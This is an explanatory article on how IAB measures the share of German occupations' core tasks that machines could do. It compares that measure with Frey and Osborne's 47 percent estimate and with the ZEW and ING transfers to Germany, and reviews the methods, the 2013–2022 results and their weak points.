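# IAB's substitution potential: counting the tasks machines could replace, compared with Frey and Osborne and ZEW

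## What did Frey and Osborne's 47 percent measure, and how was it applied to Germany?

The substitution potential of an occupation is the share of its core tasks that available computers or computer-controlled machines could do fully automatically. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, has estimated it for German occupations from 2013 onward. Katharina Dengler, who now publishes as Grienberger, and Britta Matthes developed the method at IAB using BERUFENET, a database for careers advice and job placement in which the Agency's experts describe all occupations known in Germany. In their first report, *Folgen der Digitalisierung für die Arbeitswelt* ("Consequences of digitalisation for the world of work"), Dengler and Matthes (2015) estimated that 15 percent of employees subject to social insurance contributions worked in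 occupations with a high substitution potential, meaning above 70 percent.

Much larger estimates were already circulating. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. By the spring of 2015 others had used that result to produce estimates for Germany of between 42 and 59 percent. IAB rejected these estimates because of how the original one was produced. Both sides started from the same idea in labour economics, which was then about ten years old.

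### The task approach

Firms and industries that adopt computers tend to employ more graduates. Economists commonly read this as technical change that favours skilled workers, but that does not explain what computers do that makes graduates more useful. To explain this, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could take over.

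They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them as code. Nonroutine tasks can be easy for people, and the examples they gave include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. They also distinguished mental from manual work and split nonroutine mental work in two, which gave them five types of task to measure.

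| Task type | Example | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Medical diagnosis | Strong complement to the worker |
| Nonroutine interactive | Managing others | Strong complement to the worker |
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping | Substantial substitution |
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly | Substantial substitution |
| Nonroutine manual | Truck driving | Little effect either way |

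A small model connects the task types to the labour market. Output is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, where L_R is routine labour, L_N nonroutine labour, C computer capital and β a number between 0 and 1. Because L_R and C are added together, computers are a perfect substitute for routine labour, and the wage for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing. As that price falls, firms use more routine input but buy it as machines. Nonroutine work becomes more productive, and workers at the margin move into it.

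The US data fitted this account. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by their task content on a percentile scale fixed in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 for routine manual tasks, while it rose by 6.8 for nonroutine analytic tasks and 11.5 for nonroutine interactive tasks. They left open whether the boundary between routine and nonroutine would last, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation.

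### How Frey and Osborne reached their estimate

Ten years later, the boundary appeared to have moved. Driving was a standard example of a nonroutine task, and in 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne concluded that machines were no longer limited to routine tasks. The text first circulated as a working paper, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published it in 2017.

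Frey and Osborne kept the production function of the older model but replaced routine and nonroutine labour with labour that is susceptible to computerisation and labour that is not. The second kind is work that is hard to automate because of one of three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (finding and handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They argued that everything else was already largely automatable, provided that someone gathered enough data. This is a strong premise, because it treats a task as safe only if it falls under a listed bottleneck. Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015), in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland* ("Transfer of the Frey/Osborne study to Germany"), thought the list was probably incomplete, which would make the estimates too high.

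Frey and Osborne used data from O\*NET, an online service developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks, skills and abilities of 903 occupations. After merging these into the official US occupational classification and dropping occupations without data, they had 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, about 97 percent of US employment.

They then labelled 70 of the 702 occupations by hand, choosing those they felt most confident about. They did this with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. For each occupation, they read the O\*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform its tasks, given large amounts of data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, and otherwise a 0. For instance, dishwashers and bus drivers got a 1, while registered nurses,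 lawyers and physicists got a 0.

For the remaining 632 occupations they relied on nine O\*NET variables that stand for the bottlenecks:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job requires working in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

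Eight of the nine variables record the level of an ability that a job demands. The ninth records how often the job involves working in cramped spaces. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and open-heart surgery is high. Each occupation is thus a point in nine-dimensional space, and 70 of these points are labelled.

Frey and Osborne used a statistical classifier to extend the labels to the other occupations. It assigns each occupation a hidden score f, which can take any value, and converts the score into a probability, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). They estimated f with a Gaussian process, a method that places a probability distribution over possible functions and gives more weight to smooth ones, so that occupations with similar demands receive similar scores. The probability approaches one half for occupations whose demands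 are very different from those of any labelled occupation.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Their classifier scored 0.894, compared with 0.827 for a simple linear model.

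That good score shows that the nine variables can reproduce the researchers' own judgements, but not that those judgements were right, because nobody had observed which of these occupations machines would take over. If the researchers had misjudged a whole class of jobs in the same way, the score would have been just as good.

In the final run, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on all 70 labelled occupations, and it returned a probability of automation for all 702 occupations, including those 70. They treated their labels as noisy measurements that the overall pattern could correct, and some of the corrections were large. Surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, came out at 0.38. Hunters and trappers, labelled not automatable, came out at 0.77, which put them in the high-risk group. Frey and Osborne saw such changes as the method correcting errors of judgement, but the result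 for hunters and trappers could also be a sign that the nine variables miss something about their work.

### What the 47 percent includes and leaves out

The last step is a count. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high and one below 0.3 low, and added up US employment in 2010 within each band. The high band held 47 percent, the middle one 19 percent and the low one 33 percent. In symbols, with E_i for the number of jobs in occupation i and p_i for its probability:

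share at high risk = (sum of E_i over occupations with p_i > 0.7) / (sum of all E_i)

The 47 percent is the share of US workers in 2010 whose occupation had an estimated probability of more than 70 percent of being fully automatable. It is not the probability that an average worker loses a job, or the share of working time or tasks that machines could do. Workers in an occupation are either all counted or all left out, so the figure includes every driver of heavy trucks, with a probability of 0.79, but no drivers of light delivery trucks, with 0.69, though it is doubtful that the classifier is precise enough to distinguish between them.

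Frey and Osborne gave only a loose time horizon, "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and their calculation contains no dates. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation in transport, logistics, office support and production, then a plateau until engineers overcome the bottlenecks.

Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace, and they were more open about this study's limitations than most of the later coverage. Wages, the price of equipment, labour shortages, regulation and public resistance all affect whether a firm automates, but the model includes none of them. It also leaves out new jobs. Because the probabilities refer to whole occupations, they don't account for cases in which a machine takes over some of the tasks and the worker spends the freed time on the others.

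Frey and Osborne's wording was partly responsible for the misreadings. In the same paper, they call the 47 percent "jobs at risk" and describe most workers in transport and logistics as likely to be replaced by computer capital. Bonin and colleagues objected that this wording equates the technical possibility of automation with the risk that it will happen. They interpreted the probabilities more modestly, as the likelihood that the experts would have rated an occupation automatable. This seems the safer interpretation, because the only outcomes in the data are the experts' labels.

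### Carrying the probabilities over to Germany

Nobody repeated the labelling exercise for German occupations. Researchers instead applied the American probabilities unchanged to the corresponding occupations in German employment statistics. This mostly involves converting occupation codes. The US classification does not match the German one directly, so researchers usually convert the codes through the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), and at each stage one code may correspond to several others.

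Jeremy Bowles made the first such transfer to cover the whole European Union, for the Brussels think tank Bruegel in 2014. He kept the US probabilities unchanged, converted the occupation codes to ISCO and applied the probabilities to European employment data. Bruegel's *Chart of the Week* (2014) put the result at 54 percent of EU jobs, with countries ranging from the mid-40s to over 60 percent. The Local's *Robots could take half of jobs in Germany* (2014) reported 51 percent for Germany.

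The highest German figure came from *Die Roboter kommen* ("The robots are coming"), which Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, economists at the bank ING, published on 30 April 2015. It put 18.3 million jobs, or 59 percent, under threat in their present form. Where several US codes matched one ISCO code, Brzeski and Burk averaged the probabilities, and they averaged again when converting from ISCO to the German classification. Many occupations dropped out because they had no match. The remaining 369 covered 30.9 million of about 38 million employees, and the 59 percent is a share of those 30.9 million.

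ING's figure for Germany also measures a different quantity from the 47 percent. ING's tables multiply the number of employees in each group by the group's probability to get the number of threatened jobs. The 3.5 million office workers, at 86 percent, contribute 3 million threatened jobs, and the 1.4 million managers, at 11 percent, still contribute 157,000. Dividing the total by the number of employees gives an average probability weighted by employment, whereas Frey and Osborne counted the workers in occupations above a 70 percent cutoff. Bus, car and truck drivers, for example, have a probability of 55 percent as a group, so that cutoff would exclude all of them, but Brzeski and Burk counted 650,000 of their jobs as threatened.

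The American numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the change of formula matters. If everyone in the high band had a probability of 0.85, everyone in the middle band 0.5 and everyone in the low band 0.15 (the midpoints), the average for the United States would be about 54 percent. More than half of the gap between 47 and 59 percent could therefore come from the change of formula rather than from differences between the two countries' labour markets.

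Two weeks before ING, Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn of the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim (ZEW) had delivered their own application of Frey and Osborne's estimates to Germany to the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs. They kept Frey and Osborne's 70 percent cutoff, which made their result more sensitive to how German and American occupation codes were matched. If a German occupational group corresponds to two American occupations with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35, the average and the median are both 0.65, and the whole group falls below the cutoff. Averaging barely affects a total like ING's, but it distorts a count of people above 70 percent because extreme values become rarer as the groups get coarser.

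Bonin and colleagues therefore divided the workers in each German group evenly among all the matching American occupations, so half the workers in this example would count as high risk. Actual workers are unlikely to be split so evenly. But when the team tested both methods on US data, where the original distribution was known, the even split came closer to it than the median did.

The result for Germany was 42 percent. The comparable figure for the United States is 49 percent, not 47, because the team did not have Frey and Osborne's employment data and recomputed the American share from official statistics. Germany's lower share is a little surprising, since it has more clerical and craft workers than the United States and fewer managers and academics, which by itself would suggest a higher share at risk. The team called the differences between the two distributions small, and the matching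 is too imprecise to conclude much from a gap of seven points.

Germany thus had three figures, 42, 51 and 59 percent, all derived from the same American probabilities. They differ because of choices about matching, coverage and counting, since none of the three calculations used information about what people in Germany do at work. Each assumed that German machine operators and office clerks have the same tasks as their American counterparts. Bonin and colleagues themselves doubted this, noting that an occupation endangered in the United States may not be endangered in Germany and that people within one occupation do different things. When they transferred the probabilities based on workers' own tasks in the second half of the same report, the German share fell to 12 percent.

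## How does IAB decide which tasks a machine could do, and how does it count them?

IAB's researchers judged each task that the Federal Employment Agency lists in BERUFENET separately before calculating scores for occupations. Dengler and Matthes had prepared the coding with Wiebke Paulus of the Agency's statistics department, and the three set out the rules in *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* ("Occupational tasks in the German labour market", 2014).

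### Where the core tasks come from

The Agency built its list of tasks for placing jobseekers, not for research. It goes back to a set of keywords from the 1980s that helped job centres match applicants to vacancies. The Agency's occupational experts take the entries from training and study regulations and from job advertisements. In 2014 they checked about ten new entries a month and added those that were not redundant.

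The experts mark an entry as core if the occupation is impossible to practise without it. Knitting is a core task for a knitter but only an additional one for an operator of knitting machinery. A cook has 14 core tasks, including making soups, making sauces, costing and checking deliveries, while vegan cooking and food hygiene are additional. IAB counts only core tasks and leaves out occupations for which the database lists none, which in 2013 included psychologists and all military occupations.

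In 2014 the database held about 8,000 entries for some 3,900 occupations, but the November 2013 extract the team used contained only 6,709. The 2022 data covered more than 9,000 tasks and about 4,600 occupations.

### How the coders judge a task

In the original coding, three coders independently assigned each entry on the list to one of the five task types, two routine and three nonroutine. They did not look up which occupations an entry belonged to, so each entry has the same code wherever it appears.

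The team set default codes for common words so that similar entries would get similar codes. Management, planning and design counted as nonroutine analytic, and advice and training as nonroutine interactive. Production, harvesting and operating machines counted as routine manual, and administration, testing and diagnostics as routine cognitive. Coders could depart from a default with a reason, as when they coded "mail management" as routine because computers can process incoming and outgoing post.

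When coders were unsure whether a task was routine, they researched whether a computer could currently do it. They left out entries that only help to narrow a job search, such as driving licences or client groups. If one entry combined two activities, such as tending and managing mountain forest, they gave it two codes.

The three coders sometimes disagreed. Dengler and colleagues discussed the differences and used them to sharpen the rules, but their account of the coding gives no figure for how often the coders agreed. That figure would be useful, particularly for the boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks, because decisions there affect the substitution potential. For example, deciding whether a machine can lay bricks changes the score of every occupation that includes bricklaying. Deciding whether managing people is analytic or interactive has no effect on the score, since both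 types are nonroutine.

Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024) describe the procedure for 2022 in *Consequences of technological change for the labour market*. For each task, three coders independently researched whether a computer-controlled machine or an algorithm existed that could do all of it automatically. They considered only technical feasibility, so a task counts as replaceable even if a person does it more cheaply or better, the law forbids automating it, or customers would pay more for something handmade.

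### From tasks to occupations and employees

The formula is a simple fraction:

substitution potential = number of replaceable core tasks / number of all core tasks

IAB gives each task the same weight because BERUFENET does not record how much time workers spend on it. IAB calculates the fraction for every individual occupation. But employment figures exist only for occupation types, which often combine several occupations, so IAB takes the simple average of the fractions within each type.

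Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Strukturwandel in Thüringen* ("Structural change in Thuringia"), a regional IAB report, illustrate this with typists. The occupation type contains two individual occupations, with these codes for 2022:

| Individual occupation | Core task | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand typist | Office and administrative work | Yes |
| Shorthand typist | Shorthand at over 120 syllables a minute | Yes |
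| Audio typist | Office and administrative work | Yes |
| Audio typist | Typing at up to 240 keystrokes a minute | No |
| Audio typist | Typing at over 240 keystrokes a minute | No |
| Audio typist | Transcribing dictation | Yes |

IAB counts 2 of 2 tasks as replaceable for shorthand typists (100 percent) and 2 of 4 for audio typists (50 percent). It applies the average, 75 percent, to all 42,172 employees in the occupation type. This treats the two occupations as equally common, although there may be far more audio typists than shorthand typists.

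IAB weights occupation types by employment when it combines them into larger groups. Typists and 32 related types form a segment with an average potential of 69.4 percent in Germany and 67.9 percent in Thuringia. Each type has the same score everywhere, so the difference comes entirely from how many people work in each.

IAB publishes two kinds of national figure. One is the average potential, weighted by employment, which Kropp and colleagues put at 55.0 percent for 2022. The other is the share of employees in occupations with a potential above 70 percent, which was 38 percent in the same year. The second has received more attention, but it does not mean that machines could do 38 percent of the work.

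### The results from 2013 to 2022

Dengler and Matthes found that 15 percent of employees, or 4.4 million people, worked in occupations with a high substitution potential in 2013. Another 13.2 million were in the middle band and 11.8 million in the low one. IAB has since repeated the estimate every three years. *Substitution potential of occupations* (Dengler and Matthes, 2018) reported 25 percent in the high band for 2016, and the share rose to 34 percent for 2019 and 38 percent for 2022.

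| Year | Low (up to 30%) | Middle (over 30 to 70%) | High (over 70%) | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.80 million (40%) | 13.19 million (45%) | 4.41 million (15%) | 29.4 million |
| 2016 | 8.98 million (28%) | 14.64 million (46%) | 7.94 million (25%) | 31.6 million |
| 2019 | 8.53 million (25%) | 13.59 million (41%) | 11.34 million (34%) | 33.5 million |
| 2022 | 7.06 million (21%) | 14.33 million (42%) | 13.03 million (38%) | 34.4 million |

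The number of employees in the high band almost tripled in nine years. The average potential rose much less, by 14.5 percentage points, according to Kropp and colleagues. The 2022 scores were 0 percent for skilled childcare workers, 10 percent for nurses, 85 percent for warehouse helpers and 92 percent for accounting specialists.

### Why an occupation's score changes

A score can rise because coders now judge a task to be replaceable. It can also rise or fall because BERUFENET changes the list of core tasks, or because the occupation type now contains different individual occupations. For dental technicians, both the coders' judgments and the individual occupations in the type changed.

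In 2013 this type consisted of dental technicians and orthodontic dental technicians. In both occupations, the coders considered only making wax models replaceable. That was one of seven core tasks for the dental technicians (14.3 percent) and one of four for the orthodontic technicians (25 percent), an average of 19.6 percent. By 2022 the orthodontic occupation was gone, and the type included dental laboratory assistants instead. The dental technicians still had the same seven tasks, but the coders now considered all of them replaceable except implant work (85.7 percent). All four of the assistants' tasks were replaceable, so the average rose to 92.9 percent.

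Most of this increase comes from recoding. Without the assistants, the type would still have reached 85.7 percent. The codes may have changed because new machines became available or because the coders learned of machines that already existed in 2013, and readers cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

By contrast, the score for specialists in IT user support fell from 52 to 28 percent, almost entirely because occupations were regrouped. In 2013 the type combined IT customer advisers, at 29 percent, with technicians for media and information systems, at 75 percent. By 2022 it no longer included the technicians, and its five occupations all scored between 27 and 30 percent. The lower score therefore does not show that IT support had become harder to automate.

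Changes in the task lists can also lower a score. The substitution potential of cemetery workers fell from 60 to 44 percent when trimming hedges and clearing snow became core tasks. Automation can also lower a score, because a task that machines have taken over eventually disappears from job advertisements and then from the list. Operating the till and receiving goods, for instance, are no longer core tasks for sales assistants in medical supply shops. An occupation may therefore score low because machines already do much of its work.

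For Germany as a whole, Grienberger and colleagues attribute the rise between 2019 and 2022 mainly to new technology, and only to a small extent to changes in what occupations involve. They also found that 2,234 of the 4,316 occupations listed in both years kept exactly the same score.

### Generative AI and the expert occupations

Until 2019 the potential was highest in jobs that require little or no training and lowest in what IAB calls expert occupations, which usually require at least four years of university study. Expert occupations still had the lowest average in 2022, but it had risen the most, from 26.1 to 35.8 percent. The average for specialist occupations, one level below, rose by about 5 percentage points to 49.7 percent.

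Grienberger and colleagues attribute much of this to generative AI. The coders now counted programming as replaceable, which raised software developers' scores by about 30 points. Journalists and writers went from 20 to 40 percent, radio and television announcers from 14 to 43, fashion designers from 50 to 88 and composers from 0 to 25. Dubbing actors reached 100 percent, but almost no other occupation became fully replaceable.

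These scores reflect the technology of 2022. IAB updates them every three years, so the next reference year would be 2025, but Kropp and colleagues were still using the 2022 scores in 2026. Generative AI had barely reached German workplaces when the coders made these judgements. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found in IAB's survey of establishments that 5 percent used it in 2023 and 24 percent in 2025. Grienberger and colleagues wrote that generative AI could not yet argue systematically or recognise connections, but it now can. The scores for expert occupations are therefore probably too low.

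### Weak points in the coding

IAB is most open about its assumption that every task in an occupation counts equally. If an audio typist spends 80 percent of the day on transcription and office work, machines could take over 80 percent of the typist's time, but the score is only 50 percent. Scores can be too high or too low for this reason, and BERUFENET doesn't contain the data needed to correct them.

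Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how finely the Agency's experts divide the work. Typing appears twice in the audio typist's list, once for each speed. If the experts had listed it as one task, audio typists would score 67 percent and the occupation type 83. Cooks have separate entries for soups, sauces, salads, roasts, side dishes, starters and desserts, but only one for purchasing. A machine that could cook would raise their score far more than one that could do the purchasing, however long each job takes.

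The coding is yes-or-no, so a task counts as not replaceable even if a machine can do nine tenths of it, which makes the scores too low. But the coders did not always apply the requirement of full automation strictly. They counted programming as replaceable, although Grienberger and colleagues acknowledge that AI-written code was still prone to errors and that good results depended on a person's instructions. If the coders had applied the requirement strictly to programming, the scores for expert occupations would have risen less.

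Each task gets one code for all occupations, but Kropp and colleagues concede that "packing" may mean one thing for a skilled worker in a sweet factory and another for a docker. They believe the procedure is still robust overall. That is reasonable if the errors are independent and cancel out, but an error in a widely shared task affects many occupations in the same direction. For example, "office and administrative work" is a core task of both shorthand and audio typists. If the coders had judged that it still needs a person, the score would fall to 50 percent for shorthand typists, to 25 percent for audio typists, and from 75 to 37.5 percent for their occupation type. Individual workers can partly correct for this in the Job-Futuromat, IAB's public website for the scores, by adjusting the list of tasks to match their own job.

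The last problem is the meaning of "routine". Autor and colleagues defined it by explicit rules, whereas Dengler and colleagues reclassify a task as routine as soon as a computer can do it. Their example is driving an underground train. Their definition suits a measure of what machines can do at a given date, but it makes the claim that machines can replace routine work true by definition. It also means that the routine share of an occupation can rise while the work stays the same, as it did for dental technicians.

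IAB also uses the word "routine" inconsistently. In a report on wages, IAB (2026) describes routine tasks as following a fixed sequence and being easy to standardise, and then equates a large share of them with a high substitution potential. That description fits data entry but not composing music or writing journalism, parts of which the coders have counted as replaceable since 2022.

IAB answers doubts about the coding by pointing to similar results from other measures. Kropp and colleagues report broad agreement with the methods of other research institutions and cite two comparisons. In 2023 Heß, Janssen and Leber compared the substitution potentials with values from Webb's 2019 US study. Kropp and colleagues themselves found that recent changes in the potentials fit well with an indicator of AI's influence on occupations that Gmyrek and colleagues published at the International Labour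 Organization in 2025.

This makes it less likely that the scores merely reflect the opinions of three coders in Nuremberg. But Kropp and colleagues give no correlation for either comparison, so it is hard to judge how close the agreement is. The comparison with Gmyrek and colleagues is also based on changes in the scores, and two measures can rise in the same occupations while giving different estimates of how much of the work a machine could do.

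## Why did IAB reject estimates for whole occupations, and does its case hold?

Dengler and Matthes (2018), in *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market*, argued that earlier studies overestimated automation because they did not start with tasks. In that article and related papers, IAB's researchers made four objections:

- Machines take over tasks, and almost every occupation keeps some that they cannot do.
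- Technology experts tend to overestimate what machines will do.
- American probabilities do not fit German jobs.
- A forecast has to be guessed, whereas researchers can look up what machines do today.

The objection about tasks is the strongest, and it probably accounts for most of the gap between IAB's 15 percent and the higher figures for Germany. The other three objections have some merit but do not show that those figures were too high.

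### Machines replace tasks

Tax officials are a typical case. In the 2016 coding, IAB's coders judged that software could check tax assessments and process files, but that field audits, balance-sheet analysis and enforcing tax law still needed a person, so the occupation scored 67 percent. Frey and Osborne's hand labels allow only yes or no, and either would be wrong for part of this work.

Very few occupations are fully replaceable. In 2016 about 390,000 of Germany's 31.6 million employees, or 1.2 percent, worked in occupation types where machines could do every core task. Almost no German occupation would have counted as automatable with 2016 technology by the standard of Frey and Osborne's labels. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who worked on ZEW's estimates, made the same objection as IAB in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They argued that high-risk occupations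 often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate.

This is a good argument against the idea that whole occupations will vanish, but it is less useful for judging how many jobs will be lost. If machines take over 80 percent of the work of 100 clerks, 20 clerks can do the rest, and the other 80 keep their jobs only if demand grows or the clerks take on new work.

IAB's own method also simplifies by assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. In *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany*, Kropp and Dengler (2019) concede that this may overstate the share of automatable jobs, since people in the same occupation do different tasks and jobs adapt. They add that a focus on occupations may understate how fast firms adopt new technology.

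### The judgement of technology experts

Frey and Osborne did consider tasks when they labelled their 70 occupations. IAB objects partly to their judgements about those tasks, such as that machines could do everything a bus driver does. Kropp and Dengler repeat Dengler and Matthes's suspicion that technology experts may overestimate what is technically possible, which would make the probabilities too high.

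Driving is an example that supports IAB's case. Frey and Osborne put drivers of heavy trucks in their high-risk group. In 2016 IAB's coders counted driving a train as replaceable but not driving a bus, car or truck, because no fully autonomous road vehicle was ready for the market. Truck drivers still had a substitution potential of only 36 percent in the 2022 figures that Kropp and colleagues use.

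But one example does not establish a general bias, and experts have also erred in the other direction. Frey and Osborne treated creative work as hard to automate, but by 2022 fashion designers had a substitution potential of 88 percent. Kropp and colleagues report that the scores for translators and interior designers rose by 83 points between 2013 and 2022, so their 2013 scores would have been very poor forecasts.

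IAB's coders are experts making judgements too. They look for existing machines instead of imagining future ones, which limits how far they can overestimate what machines can do. But they still have to decide whether a machine does the whole task, and a product may do less than its maker claims.

### American probabilities for German jobs

In *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment*, Dengler (2016) presented the substitution potentials as a response to doubts about whether Frey and Osborne's results apply to Germany. Because BERUFENET describes German occupations, IAB can directly take into account the country's labour market and training system.

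This could matter for skilled workers, who in Germany usually have at least two years of vocational training. In 2013 skilled and unskilled occupations both had a potential of about 45 percent, although one would expect machines to be able to do less of the skilled work. Only more complex occupations scored lower. An estimate that uses probabilities for American occupations could easily miss this pattern.

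Converting US occupation codes to German ones through the international classification also loses detail. The US classification has 840 occupations, the international one 436 and the German one 1,286 occupation types. On average, about two American occupations share one international code, which covers about three German types. Differences between American occupations that share a code disappear in the first step and cannot be restored in the second.

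These are sound reasons to distrust the scores of individual German occupations, but they don't explain why the national estimates were so high. Averaging the probabilities would usually lower the count of workers in occupations above 70 percent. Differences between the two countries could make the American probabilities too high for some German occupations and too low for others.

### The recalculation for 2013

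The best test of IAB's case is a calculation that doesn't use the American probabilities. In the 2018 article, Dengler and Matthes used German data for 2013 to compare two assumptions. About 47 percent of German employees worked in a substitutable occupation if whole occupations are replaceable, compared with 15 percent if only certain tasks are.

This supports the objection about tasks, because the higher figure didn't require converting American codes or making a forecast. It also weakens the objection about American data, because German data give a similarly high result for whole occupations. Differences between the two countries therefore probably explain little of the gap.

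The higher figure depends on the cutoff above which a whole occupation counts as replaceable. In 2013, 15 percent of employees worked in occupations with a potential above 70 percent, and 60 percent in occupations with a potential above 30 percent. If Dengler and Matthes applied a lower cutoff to the same scores, it must have been between 30 and 70 percent. About a third of all employees would also count as working in a replaceable occupation even though at least 30 percent of its core tasks could not be done by machines.

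The match with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent does not confirm either figure, because theirs is about what machines might do at some later date, while the German figure is about the machines available in 2013. The totals could also match even if the two methods gave different results for most occupations.

### A snapshot and a forecast

Dengler and Matthes write that they are estimating existing technological possibilities, not making a forecast. This makes their estimates easier to check. Anyone who doubts that a machine can make a dental prosthesis can look for such a machine, whereas nobody could look up in 2013 whether the probability for truck drivers should be 0.79 or 0.4. Frey and Osborne's forecast is hard to check even now because its time horizon is loose, and two decades from 2013 would end in 2033.

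But IAB also used its snapshot to judge the forecasts. According to IAB's summary of the 2018 article, Dengler and Matthes maintain that earlier studies "clearly overestimated" the likelihood of automation, and that 15 percent of employees are at risk, not 50. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because both figures could be right. Machines may have been able to do most of the work of 15 percent of employees in 2013 and may be able to do most of the work of 47 percent by 2033.

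The wording "at risk" has the same fault as Frey and Osborne's "jobs at risk". Dengler went further in 2016 and wrote that the findings showed fears of massive job losses to be unfounded, but the measure cannot show that because it leaves out costs, law and future technology.

IAB's later figures make the 15 percent look even less suitable as an argument against a forecast. The share of employees in high-potential occupations rose to 38 percent by 2022. In their report on the 2016 scores, Dengler and Matthes concluded that occupations were changing more slowly than the potential uses of new technology. The rise slowed to 4 points between 2019 and 2022, but even at that pace the share would reach 47 percent around 2029, within Frey and Osborne's two decades.

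That would show that IAB rejected the size of Frey and Osborne's figure too confidently. It would not prove Frey and Osborne right, because the two studies count different things.

### What the 70 percent cutoff hides

Frey and Osborne and IAB both use a threshold of 70 percent, which makes their figures look more comparable than they are. Frey and Osborne's percentage is the probability, estimated by a classifier, that an occupation is automatable. IAB's is the share of an occupation's core tasks that machines could already do. If an occupation has a substitution potential of 80 percent, then by IAB's coding machines cannot yet do a fifth of its core tasks, so it cannot be fully automated with current technology.

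IAB's researchers have not always distinguished between the two meanings. Dengler wrote that manufacturing occupations had an average potential of more than 70 percent and that, according to Frey and Osborne, this represented a very high risk.

A cutoff also leaves out much of the work machines could do. Suppose three occupations employ 100 people each and have the same number of core tasks, of which machines can do 80, 60 and 40 percent. Only the first occupation passes the cutoff, so a third of the employees count as working in a high-potential occupation. But machines can do 60 percent of all the tasks, and more than half of the replaceable tasks (100 of every 180) are in the two occupations below the cutoff.

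Small changes near the cutoff can have large effects. If a new machine raises the middle occupation's potential from 60 to 71 percent, the share of employees in high-potential occupations doubles from 33 to 67 percent, even though average potential rises by less than 4 percentage points.

Similarly, the whole group of office and secretarial staff, more than 31,000 employees in Thuringia alone, moved from the middle band to the high one. Kropp and colleagues put their potential at 59 percent in 2013 and 82 percent in 2022. Such moves help explain why the national share in the high band rose so much faster than the average potential.

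The cutoff can also exaggerate differences between groups of workers. In 2016, 34 percent of men and 15 percent of women worked in occupations with a high substitution potential. But many mostly female occupations were just below the 70 percent cutoff, and many mostly male ones were just above it. The average potential is a better measure for most comparisons, and IAB would have avoided some confusion by putting it first.

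### Employment since 2013

If firms were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, employment should have grown more slowly where the potential was higher. Dengler and Matthes found this pattern in the 2018 article. IAB's researchers also calculated how strong it was between 2013 and 2016, using 1,067 occupation types and counting each part-time worker as half a full-time one.

In that calculation, a substitution potential 10 points higher in 2013 was associated with employment growth about 1.1 points lower over the three years. The difference fell to about 0.8 points when the researchers controlled for employees' age, sex, qualifications, nationality and working hours. It barely changed when they also controlled for region, firm size and fixed-term contracts.

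The simple version of the calculation implies growth of about 10 percent for an occupation with no replaceable tasks and about 1 percent for one with a potential of 80 percent. Predicted employment falls only when the potential exceeds about 92 percent. So most occupations with a high potential were still growing on average, but slowly. The potential by itself accounted for about 14 percent of the differences in growth between occupations, and the researchers warned against treating the link as causal.

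The link looks weaker over a longer period. Kropp and colleagues compared the 2013 potentials with the change in each occupation's number of employees up to 2024. For Germany as a whole, they describe the link as negative but not very pronounced. In Thuringia it was slightly positive, so occupations with a higher potential tended to gain more employees. The Thuringian result was statistically significant, but they considered it too small to matter.

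Warehouse helpers account for much of Thuringia's result. Their potential was 66 percent in 2013, yet by 2024 the state had 5,700 more of them, the largest increase of any occupation. Skilled warehouse workers gained almost 2,500 jobs, while two occupations with a low potential each lost about 2,000. Kropp and colleagues mention online retail as a source of new jobs in logistics. Germany as a whole gained almost 208,000 warehouse helpers between 2012 and 2018.

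Bank clerks, by contrast, lost more jobs between 2012 and 2018 than any other occupation in Germany. Kropp and Dengler list them among the highly substitutable occupations, which therefore had both the largest gains and the largest losses.

Thuringia's employment did shift slightly towards work that is harder to automate. Kropp and colleagues calculated that the state's average potential would have been 57.3 percent, instead of the actual 55.8 percent, if every occupation had kept its 2013 share of employment. The shift is compatible with the slightly positive link because that link concerns numbers of employees and the 2013 scores, while this calculation uses employment shares and the 2022 scores. Both effects are small. Kropp and colleagues conclude that employment depends mainly on other causes, such as economic change, unfilled vacancies and the opening or closing of large firms.

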